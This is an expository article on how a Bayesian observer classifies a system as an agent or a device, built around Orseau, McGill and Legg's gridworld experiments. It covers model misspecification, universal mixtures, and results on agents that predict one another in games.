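# Classifying a system as agent or device when none of the observer's models is right

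## How does a Bayesian observer decide whether a system is an agent or a device?

Some systems are easiest to predict as *agents*, from what they are trying to achieve, and others as *devices*, from a rule that links inputs to outputs. One statistical method for choosing between these descriptions uses a Bayesian observer, usually a computer program. The observer starts with a set of hypotheses about how the system picks its actions and gives each one a prior probability. As the system acts, the observer shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the actions well.

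The method is straightforward when one of the observer's hypotheses is true. When all of them are false, it is much less clear what the observer will conclude and what determines that conclusion. They are all likely to be false if the system is a planner that searches further ahead or knows more than the hypotheses allow for. The observer then sees moves that its model of an agent does not predict. It might classify the system as a device, credit it with a simpler goal than the real one, or find its behaviour no easier to predict than noise.

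The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an earlier, non-statistical version of this difficulty in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He imagined a person trying to predict a chess computer by working out the most rational move in each position. The prediction may fail simply because the person is worse than the computer at finding that move.

### Dennett's stances

Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, the observer works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, the observer ignores the physics and assumes the thing will do what it was designed to do. For example, one can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out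 what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires given those beliefs.

An observer can apply the intentional stance to almost anything by choosing beliefs and desires that fit its behaviour. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one could credit with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everyone already knew that, so the attribution adds no predictive power. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often gives predictions that no other practical method can supply.

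One can try to measure predictive power, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice of stance into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and uses "device" for the physical one, though most of its devices are reactive rules like "turn right at a wall", which are not much like physics. Two of Dennett's examples illustrate the distinction. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newtonian physics directly gives the parabola it follows, while saying that it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of the curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

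The third example is a game-playing computer, specifically the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This neural network can play Go at a high level by reacting to the board, without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The observer would therefore strongly favor the agent description, even though the network does no planning when it moves. Calling a system an "agent" in this sense means only that the agent description works better, whatever machinery is inside.

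### Two mixtures and nothing else

At each time step $t$ the system receives an observation $x_t$ and returns an action $y_t$. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. A *device hypothesis* $d$ is such a rule written down directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The observer does not bet on a single device. It averages over a whole set of them, each with a prior weight $w_d$:

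$$M_d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})=\sum_{d} w_d\, d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T}).$$

This average, or mixture, is the probability that the device side as a whole gave to the actions that the system took.

The goal side has the same form,

$$M_g(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})=\sum_{u} w_u\, \pi_u(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T}),$$

but a goal does not give action probabilities by itself, so the observer has to derive them. Here $u$ is a utility function, a score for how well things are going. For each $u$ the observer computes the value of every available action: the total utility to expect after taking it, with later utility discounted, if the system acts optimally from then on. The actions with the highest value form the set of best actions, $\mathcal{Y}^*_t$.

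A perfectly rational system would only ever choose from that set, and a single slip would then refute the hypothesis outright. To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues use *epsilon-greedy* policies, which take a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action otherwise:

$$\pi_{u,\epsilon}(y_t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-\epsilon}{|\mathcal{Y}^*_t|} & \text{if } y_t \text{ is a best action,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal{Y}|-|\mathcal{Y}^*_t|} & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

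The observer does not know $\epsilon$ either, so it averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The integral has a closed form. If there are four actions and exactly one of them is best on every step, it reduces to

$$\pi_u(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})=\frac{1}{3^{\,T^-}}\cdot\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}},$$

where $T^+$ is the number of steps on which the system took the best action and $T^-$ is the number on which it did not. The ratio $T^+/T$ is the *match rate*. For an invented trajectory of ten steps with nine matches, the formula gives $\frac13\cdot\frac1{11}\cdot\frac1{10}$, or 1 in 330. Blind guessing among four actions would give the same ten actions a probability of about one in a million. One slip in ten does the goal hypothesis little harm.

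The formula depends only on how many times the system departed from what the observer considers the best action, not on when it did so or whether the departures had anything in common. Systematic departures therefore have the same effect on the result as an equal number of random ones.

Finally the observer puts the two sides together with equal prior weight, $M_s=\frac12 M_d+\frac12 M_g$, and Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability after taking the behaviour into account:

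$$P(\text{agent}\mid y_{1:T},x_{1:T})=\frac{M_g(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})}{M_d(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})+M_g(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})}.$$

Orseau and colleagues state that this sum assumes one mixture or the other explains any trajectory, "and nothing else". The probabilities of "agent" and "device" therefore add up to one whatever the system does, so the observer cannot answer "neither". Suppose the goal mixture assigned the observed actions a probability of $10^{-60}$ and the device mixture assigned them $10^{-63}$. Both predictions may be very poor, but only their ratio affects the result, so the observer reports "agent" with probability 0.999.

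In principle the assumption can be harmless, since a universal prior puts every computable input-output rule on the device side. The experiments used much smaller sets.

### The gridworld

The test domain is a small maze of square cells. A yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it, and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) hang at fixed positions. The experimenter can steer the triangle through any sequence of actions, and the program scores the resulting trajectory.

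The observer has four goal hypotheses, one per balloon. Each gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else, and includes a full map of the maze. The observer solves the maze for each goal in advance, so it knows the best action from every cell.

The device hypotheses use far less information. Each is a table that assigns an action to every *context*, which consists of the kind of cell in front of the triangle (wall, empty, or one of the four colours) and the triangle's last action. With six kinds of cell and four possible last actions, there are 24 contexts and therefore $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic tables. The observer also allows for tables with some randomness, and it learns the table as it watches. The predicted probability of an action in a context is the number of times the system has already taken that action there plus one, divided by the number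 of visits plus four. On the first visit, each action has probability 1/4. If the system has taken the same action on all ten visits to a context, the predicted probability that it will do so again is 11/14.

Neither set of hypotheses contains the other. Device hypotheses don't include position, so they can't distinguish one corridor from another. The only purpose a goal hypothesis can represent is reaching one of four balloons.

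### From log loss to odds

Probabilities of whole trajectories are awkwardly small, so Orseau and colleagues report their negative logarithms. The *log loss* of a hypothesis is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, measured in *nats*. The loss is 0 nats for an event with predicted probability 1, 0.69 nats for probability 1/2, and 1.39 nats for probability 1/4. Because the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied together, the loss for a trajectory is the sum of the losses at each step.

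Write $L_d$ for the loss of the device mixture and $L_g$ for that of the goal mixture. With equal priors, dividing the posterior for "agent" by the posterior for "device" leaves

$$\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}=\frac{M_g}{M_d}=e^{L_d-L_g}.$$

Each nat of advantage multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so an advantage of 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1. The losses below are the published values, and the odds follow from them by the formula.

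| Trajectory | Device loss | Goal loss | Difference | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 19.47 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 6.85 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 11.49 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 25.46 | 110 billion to 1 for device |

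(For wall-following the paper prints a margin of 17.24 nats, where its own two losses give 25.46. The verdict is the same on either figure.)

The circling run lasted 25 steps. A loop that turned on every step across open floor would use only four of the 24 contexts, about six times each, and the counting rule would give it a loss of 18.1 nats, very close to the published loss. If the loop was of that kind, nearly all the device loss comes from learning four table entries. The goal mixture does worse than chance on the same run. Its loss is 37.48 nats, while guessing each of the 25 actions at random gives a loss of $25\ln 4$, or 34.7 nats.

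The magenta run has the narrowest margin in the table, even though the triangle goes straight to the balloon. Moving in a straight line is also easy to describe as a reaction ("if the way ahead is clear, carry on"), so the device side stays within 7 nats of the agent side.

The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. A test of optimality alone would mark the triangle down heavily for this. The Bayesian comparison still favours "agent", because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a reactive table predicts the route even less well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which compares a language-model agent's trajectories in a grid world with the optimal policy, warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Epsilon gives the observer some protection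 against confusing the two. However, it allows for a system that is worse than the observer's ideal planner, and a capable planner differs from that ideal by being better.

Following walls is the least convincing of the four tests. Orseau and colleagues grant that one may be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but reply that the purpose seems to disappear once one sees the simple rule behind the behaviour. That may be right, but the odds of 110 billion to 1 don't test it. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the odds compare a wall-following rule only with very poor balloon-seekers.

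They also scored a trajectory that changes goals midway and one made of random moves. None of these trials used a planner more capable than the observer's goal hypotheses assume.

### Measuring how wrong a hypothesis is

The observer can use log loss to determine which hypothesis predicted better, but log loss alone doesn't show how far a hypothesis is from the truth, because some loss is unavoidable when the system behaves randomly.

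Take an invented system with two actions that goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 on every step. Someone who knew these numbers exactly would still lose 0.50 nats per step on average. Now suppose an observer has two hypotheses. Hypothesis A gives "left" a probability of 0.6, and its average loss is 0.59 nats per step. Hypothesis B gives "left" a probability of 0.99, and its average loss is 0.93. The excess over the unavoidable 0.50, which is 0.09 for A and 0.43 for B, is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the hypothesis from the truth. For true probabilities $p$ and predicted probabilities $q$ it is

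$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The excess is zero when the model's policy and the true policy agree, and positive otherwise. When the policy depends on the history, we average the excess over the histories that the true policy produces. This average per step is the *KL divergence rate*.

B does much worse because it loses 4.6 nats every time the system goes right, which happens on a fifth of all steps. This is true even though its probability of 0.99 is slightly closer to the true 0.8 than 0.6 is (0.19 away rather than 0.20). Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a hypothesis that hedges can beat one that is usually right but occasionally assigns a very low probability to what happens.

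This observer's set of hypotheses is *misspecified*, meaning it does not contain the process that produced the data. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal this. After 100 steps, the data favor A over B by about 34 nats on average. With equal priors, that gives odds of roughly 400 trillion to 1, so the observer is practically certain of A even though A is false.

### The verdict is relative to the observer

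Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and in their formulas the posterior depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how much weight each gets. A small change can undo a lopsided verdict. Suppose that, for the earlier loop that turns on every step across open floor, the device hypotheses react only to the cell in front and no longer to the last action. That cell is always empty, so the observer now sees a single context in which the triangle does four different things about equally often. By the counting rule, the device loss rises from 18.1 nats to 37.8. The published goal loss for circling is 37.48, so the probability of "agent" is about 59 per cent, whereas the original device hypotheses made "device" nearly certain. This calculation is illustrative and assumes that the published run was a loop of this kind.

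*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this relativity is a feature of agency in general. It starts from an account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. To check these conditions, an observer must choose where to draw the boundary, which variables to use when asking what caused an action, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The system does not determine these choices, which together make up a *reference frame*. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", so the observer needs some principle for dismissing that goal as empty. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal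 proof to future work. In the agent-device test, the observer's choice about what counts as pursuing a goal is the list of hypotheses and the prior.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude more sceptically that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only how a system relates to the modelling framework, not any objective property of the system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting cheese and random wandering is indistinguishable from seeking it. This example is less of a problem for the 2018 formula than for some other measures. If all four actions are equally good for a goal, the epsilon-greedy rule splits the probability evenly among them, so an observer who adds that goal predicts no better than by guessing.

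*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) poses a sharper challenge by proving that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and believed environment. In one such combination, the system believes that it can't succeed if it ever deviates from what it actually does. Being optimal for some such combination therefore doesn't show that a system is an agent. The paper argues that mechanistic and goal-based descriptions are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour and should not be treated as competing hypotheses. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) adds that the 2018 method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents.

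The theorem rules out any test that only checks whether a suitable goal exists, but it is a weaker objection to a weighted comparison. If the observer admits tailor-made goals, the goal-based models can match any deterministic device, and the verdict depends on how much prior weight the observer gives those goals. The gridworld experiment avoids this problem because its four goals are hand-picked and its maze is known. McGregor and colleagues suspect that tailor-made attributions will rarely be fruitful, and they say that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another. Predictive success under a prior is one way to rank them, though someone has to choose the prior.

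Other researchers prefer to look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, instead of comparing how well two stances predict. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone is inadequate evidence, partly because systems that behave alike can have very different internal mechanisms. AlphaGo's policy network is a fair example. But an observer who can see only the system's observations and actions can't use either approach.

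Dennett wrote in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. In *True Believers* he admits that his presentation has sometimes invited a radically relativist reading, which he tries to discourage. He calls it intolerable that something should be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, he argues, but how well it would work is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from particle physics. He argues that they would still miss something real if they did not see that countless different finger movements all amount to ordering 500 shares of General Motors. For the agent-device test, he is at least half right, since any two observers who share the same hypotheses,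 prior and trajectory will calculate the same posterior. But his Martians understand the stockbroker's physics completely, whereas an observer facing a capable planner may be unable to work out the best action, and the observer's goal hypotheses can fail as a result.

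## When does the true policy lie outside every hypothesis?

Giving the true policy zero prior probability is harmless if the prior puts enough weight on policies close to it. The gridworld observer spreads its prior evenly over all values of epsilon, so for a system that errs on one step in ten, the exact hypothesis "epsilon is 0.1" starts with a probability of zero. But the prior gives plenty of weight to values close to 0.1, so the observer soon predicts about as well as someone who knew the number. The harmful case is when every hypothesis has a KL divergence rate of at least some fixed positive amount, so even the closest one keeps predicting worse than the true policy would. Waiting does not help then, because more data weakens the influence of a poor prior but generally can't make up for a wrong model (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*).

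### Closed, complete and open

In 1994 the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted model comparisons by what the person making them believes about the list of models.

In an *M-closed* comparison, one of the listed models generated the data, and the task is to identify which one. This is rarely literally true. *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) gives the example of a computer simulation in which one of the candidates produces the observations. The same could happen in the gridworld. Orseau and colleagues print a complete 24-entry table for following walls, and if a triangle obeyed this table, its policy would be one of the observer's device hypotheses.

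In an *M-complete* comparison, the true model is not on the list, but the observer can judge the simpler candidates against a richer model that expresses what it expects. For example, an engineer who can run a planner's source code might still want to know whether "it is heading for the blue balloon" is a good summary of what the planner does.

In an *M-open* comparison, the observer has no richer model to use instead. According to *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019), the observer accepts that the true model is not on the list but cannot specify it explicitly, because doing so is too difficult conceptually or computationally, or because the observer lacks the time or expertise. Someone watching a capable planner is in this position. The planner's policy may be a definite program stored on a disk, but the observer can't produce its action probabilities.

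Statisticians do not all use "M-open" this way. *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) reserves it for data that no stochastic process generates, such as the next great novel, which no model could usefully predict. It counts protein synthesis as M-complete, since we may be convinced that a model exists even if we can't write it down. By that standard a chess engine would be M-complete too. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) instead treats the "data generating process" as the beliefs that the observer would reach after unlimited reflection, which any workable model can only approximate. The reading based on the observer's limits is the useful one for the agent-device test, because the observer needs predictions it can calculate, and the mere existence of a true model doesn't provide them.

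It is also unclear what the posterior means once the comparison is no longer M-closed. *Model selection as point estimation* (Gutiérrez-Peña, 2022) summarises Bernardo and Smith's view as being that it then "does not make sense" to assign probabilities to the models. If so, "agent with probability 0.999" can't be a degree of belief that some goal hypothesis is true, but the number can still serve as a score. Jewson reviews a result by Bissiri and colleagues (2016) that Bayes' rule finds the weighting that best trades off low log loss on the data against closeness to the prior, and this trade-off doesn't require any of the models to be true.

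### Getting past both sides

A planner is outside every hypothesis only if the goal side and the device side both fail to contain it.

The simplest case is a system with a goal that isn't among the observer's hypotheses. Suppose the triangle tries to stay as far as possible from the nearest balloon. None of the four goals in the gridworld describes this. Orseau and colleagues do cover some unlisted goals, because they also use a *switching prior*, which averages over sequences of goals and gives a probability of $1/(t+1)$ to a change of goal at step $t$. A triangle that tours all four balloons can then be described as having four goals in a row. A switch at step 20 lowers the log prior probability by $\ln 21$, about 3 nats, plus 1.1 nats for picking one of the other three balloons if they are equally likely. Over a long tour, better predictions of the triangle's moves can make up for this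 penalty. But no sequence of balloon-seeking goals describes a triangle that keeps away from balloons.

The true policy can also lie outside every hypothesis when the observer has listed the right goal, because the system may pursue that goal better than the observer's model of an agent does. A goal hypothesis combines a goal with a model of the environment and a procedure for working out the best action. In the gridworld, the model and the procedure are both perfect, so no system could plan better than the observer's ideal. In a game as large as chess, the observer can't compute an exact solution and has to stop searching at some point.

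In an invented example, a system repeatedly chooses between 1 point immediately and 5 points on the fourth step. Points lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. The system plans four steps ahead, so it values the options at 1 and $5\times0.9^3$, or about 3.6, and always takes the delayed points. An observer that looks only two steps ahead values them at 1 and 0 and predicts that the system will take the immediate point. It records an error at every choice, even though it has the system's goal ("collect points") right.

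Extra knowledge has the same effect as extra search. If the triangle knows of a gap in a wall that the observer's map shows as solid, it may walk directly away from the balloon it is trying to reach. The framework of Orseau and colleagues allows for an uncertain environment that the system learns about as it goes, so the observer could add maps with gaps in them, but it would have to think of the right gap. An observer that admits every possible belief about the environment has a different problem, because McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy fits some combination of goal and belief.

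A policy lies outside the device hypotheses only if it uses information that the contexts leave out, such as position in the gridworld. In a maze with 50 open cells there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, deterministic policies that react to position. The observer's device tables can express at most $4^{24}$ of these, which is fewer than one in a thousand trillion. Ruling out the tables in practice is harder than these counts suggest, because one short run visits only a few cells and a table can fit those by luck, as it nearly did on the way to the magenta balloon. A long run through varied surroundings is much harder to fit.

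One remedy is a bigger device class. A class that included every neural network of the right size would contain AlphaGo's policy network.

### A mixture that leaves nothing out

Orseau and colleagues write that, with unlimited computing power, the best device mixture would be a variant of one that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It would include every program in a fixed general-purpose programming language that takes a history and returns a probability for each action. A program $d$ of $\ell_d$ bits gets a prior weight of $w_d=2^{-\ell_d}$, so each additional bit halves the weight.

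Now let the true policy be any computable policy at all, and call its program $d^*$. The mixture adds up terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as the single term for $d^*$. Taking negative logarithms gives a bound on how much more the mixture can lose than the truth:

$$L_{M_d}-L_{d^*}\;\le\;\ell_{d^*}\ln 2 .$$

The bound limits the total excess over the whole trajectory, however long, so the average excess per step shrinks towards zero. This is a serious objection to the idea that a capable planner lies outside every hypothesis, because if the planner is a computer program, the mixture already contains it and the observer will learn to predict it nearly perfectly.

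The guarantee can be uninformative for many moves. A planner whose program fills a megabyte has 8 million bits, so the mixture could lose up to 5.5 million nats more than the true policy. In a game with 30 legal moves per turn, guessing loses 3.4 nats per move, so the bound does not guarantee that the mixture beats guessing until about move 1.6 million. But a capable planner can be a short program. A program that searches a game tree repeats the same few operations, and changing its search depth from four moves to forty changes one number. If the program takes 10,000 bits, the mixture is guaranteed to beat guessing after about 2,000 moves. The prior weight depends only on a program's length, not its running time, so planners that search very far pose no special problem for this mixture.

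They do pose a problem for the verdict. Any general-purpose language can express a program that reads in a goal, works out the best actions and returns the epsilon-greedy probabilities, as long as a program can compute those actions at all. Call this program the *interpreter* and let $c$ be its length in bits, with the map of the environment included. Put the interpreter in front of a goal description of $\ell_u$ bits, and the result is a device program of $\ell_u+c$ bits that behaves exactly as the goal hypothesis does. The cost of describing an agent as a device, as Orseau and colleagues put it, therefore never exceeds the cost of the interpreter. If the goals have prior weights of $2^{-\ell_u}$, it follows that

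$$M_d\;\ge\;2^{-c}M_g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}\;\le\;2^{c}.$$

With an interpreter of 2,000 bits, the goal side can lead by at most 1,386 nats. This limit would not affect short experiments, since "agent" led by only 11.5 nats on the slow route to the blue balloon. But the limit stays fixed as evidence accumulates, so after a million steps the lead can average at most 0.0014 nats per step. The limit also depends on the programming language. If the language has a built-in planning command, $c$ is close to zero and the observer can hardly ever favour "agent" over "device", even for a system that plans very well.

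The argument also works in reverse if the goal side admits tailor-made goals. A wrapper of fixed length turns any deterministic device program into a goal that assigns 1 to doing what the device would do and 0 to anything else, and averaging over epsilon adds only $\ln(T+1)$ nats. When both sides are this rich, the observer predicts very well but has little basis for calling the system an agent or a device.

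### Why a real observer cannot use it

Nobody can compute this mixture, because some of the programs in the sum never finish and no general procedure identifies which. An observer can approach the true value from below by running more programs for longer, but it never knows how large the remaining error is.

No computable observer can take the mixture's place either, by a standard diagonal argument. Given any observer program that assigns probabilities to four actions, we can build a system that runs the program on the history so far and takes the action to which the observer assigns the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/4, so the observer loses at least 1.39 nats on every step and never does better than guessing. Yet the system follows a deterministic rule only a few lines longer than the observer's code, and needs only enough computing power to run the observer. The argument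 shows that for every observer with limited computing power, there is a computable system it cannot predict. It does not show that capable planners are usually unpredictable, since a planner pursuing a balloon has no reason to behave like this.

The *speed prior*, a computable alternative that Orseau and colleagues discuss, also takes into account how long a program needs to produce its output. This greatly weakens the interpreter argument, because running the interpreter takes time, so the observer can again distinguish agents from devices. But a device program that exactly matches a capable planner gets very little weight if it searches for a long time. Orseau and colleagues also point out that everything may look like an agent if goals can imitate any device and the time needed to compute their best actions isn't counted. They suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals,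 which gives a weight of $2^{-2\ell_u}$. This correction is ad hoc, since doubling the penalty has no clear connection to the computing time left out on the goal side. Moreover, an observer that is weaker than the planner can't obtain the best actions without computing them.

Sometimes the observer can write down the right hypothesis but can't use it. "Always play a move that secures the best result against perfect defence" defines a chess policy in one sentence, and a short program would carry it out given enough time. But to apply Bayes' rule, the observer needs the probability that this policy gives to the observed move, and can't calculate it before the game is over. The comparison is therefore M-open for computational reasons, and the objection from universal mixtures holds only for an observer with unlimited computing power.

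### When both sides predict each other

Even if the observer has as much computing power as the system, a different obstacle appears when the system is also predicting the observer. Game theorists have studied this obstacle for decades.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who play the same game repeatedly and start with beliefs about one another's strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the players' actual strategies, Bayesian updating eventually leads to accurate predictions, and players who maximise their expected utility end up in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. A prior meets this condition if it contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives the true strategies some positive probability, however small. The theorem assumes ideal players who can always find a best response to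 their beliefs, and it does not involve any particular machine.

Beliefs that satisfy the condition are surprisingly hard to find, because each player's best response has to be among the strategies that the others consider possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example that works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy under consideration cooperates until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any prior over these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response can fall outside the set. Leike and colleagues call that typical, since a Bayesian agent "usually needs to be more powerful than its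 environment".

This failure can occur in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Suppose that each player models the other as a coin with an unknown bias, and that neither knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. On every turn, each player calculates that one side is at least slightly better and plays it for certain. So neither behaves like a coin, and both true strategies lie outside what the players considered possible.

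This example comes from Foster and Young (2001), *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, which also shows that better beliefs would not help. If I can predict that you will play tails, I will choose my best reply for certain. If you can predict that, you will switch, and my prediction will be wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when two actions are exactly equally good. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn once from a continuous range, so exact ties have probability zero. For zero-sum games like matching pennies, in which every equilibrium involves randomising over all the actions, they prove that if these random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other. This holds for any learning rule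 based on observed actions, even if the players plan for the long term. The players are already perfectly rational, so more computing power would not help them.

Leike and colleagues avoided the problem by building a class of policies that contains every computable policy and also the Bayes-optimal policies for a wide range of priors over the class itself. The policies run on probabilistic Turing machines (idealised computers that can flip coins) with access to a *reflective oracle*. A machine can query the oracle about whether some machine, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given value. A machine that queries the oracle about itself and then does the opposite would create a paradox, but the oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. For example, if the value is one half and the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time,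 which is consistent with the oracle's answers. Players may also have to learn what game they are in. Bayes-optimal play can then fail because it explores too little, so Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Such players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem. Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuous range, where almost all numbers are uncomputable, whereas the reflective-oracle results are about computable games.

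No ordinary program can implement a reflective oracle, but at least one is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that converges to the right one without ever indicating when it is close. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that some limit-computable strategies work in every computable multi-player game, in the sense that the probability that each player's policy is close to a best response converges to 1. It also reports that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known repeated game, and supplies a proof for that case.

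*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the hypothesis class includes every computable universe. Reflective oracles again provide the grain of truth. The agents converge to a state in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. An agent can then cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do.

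These results are all about mutual prediction, and someone who watches a planner without taking part is in a different position. Foster and Young note that although the players have trouble predicting each other, an outside observer may still see regularities in their average behaviour. In matching pennies, for instance, players who respond to each other's past frequencies of heads and tails settle into the equilibrium frequencies in the long run, without necessarily learning to predict each other's next move. Similarly, an observer might predict the outcome of a planner's efforts without predicting its moves. A passive observer faces no feedback loop, because the planner's policy is the same whether or not anyone is watching. The only question is whether the observer can compute that policy or something close to it. A reflective oracle would be no help in practice, since the observer is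 already short of computing power. The remark by Leike and colleagues about needing to be more powerful than the environment still applies, and an observer of a capable planner is at a disadvantage. The feedback loop returns if the planner also models the observer and has a stake in how it is classified.

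## Where does the posterior go when every hypothesis is wrong?

Under fairly broad conditions, the posterior moves towards the hypothesis with the lowest KL divergence rate, even if that hypothesis describes the system poorly. The proof for two hypotheses takes a few lines.

### Two fixed hypotheses

Let $\pi^*$ be the true policy, and let $A$ and $B$ be two false hypotheses with prior weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. Write $A_t$, $B_t$ and $\pi^*_t$ for the probabilities that each gave to the action at step $t$. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule and dividing by the number of steps gives

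$$\frac1T\ln\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})}=\frac1T\ln\frac{w_A}{w_B}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi^*_t}{B_t}-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi^*_t}{A_t}.$$

The prior term is a constant divided by $T$, so it vanishes. Each of the two sums is the average extra loss of a hypothesis compared with the true policy. If these averages settle down to their expected values, they tend to the KL divergence rates $h_B$ and $h_A$, and therefore

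$$\frac1T\ln\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})}\;\longrightarrow\;h_B-h_A .$$

If $A$ is closer to the truth, its odds against $B$ grow roughly like $e^{T(h_B-h_A)}$. In the earlier example, the system goes left with probability 0.8, hypothesis $A$ (0.6) has a rate of 0.09, and hypothesis $B$ (0.99) has a rate of 0.43. An observer who starts out a million to one in favour of $B$ will, on average, reach even odds after about 41 steps.

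Only the difference between the rates matters, so two hypotheses with rates of 5.09 and 5.43 would separate just as fast, even though both would be very poor models.

### From Berk to Shalizi

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives the first general result of this kind. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the *asymptotic carrier*, the set of hypotheses closest to the truth. This set may contain several hypotheses when the model is wrong, rather than the single one it contains when the model is correct. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles on a fixed division of probability among them. A sequel, *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970), gives conditions under which the posterior converges to one hypothesis.

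Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to very large classes of hypotheses, such as all smooth curves. Their proof requires the prior to put enough weight near the closest hypothesis, and it limits how complex the class may be. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give counterexamples showing that the condition on the prior is not enough by itself. In one application of the 2006 result, a statistician fits a curve assuming that the errors are normally distributed, and the posterior can still concentrate around the right curve when they aren't. By analogy, an observer with a wrong model of a system's mistakes might still identify the right goal, provided that the mistakes don't systematically favour another hypothesis.

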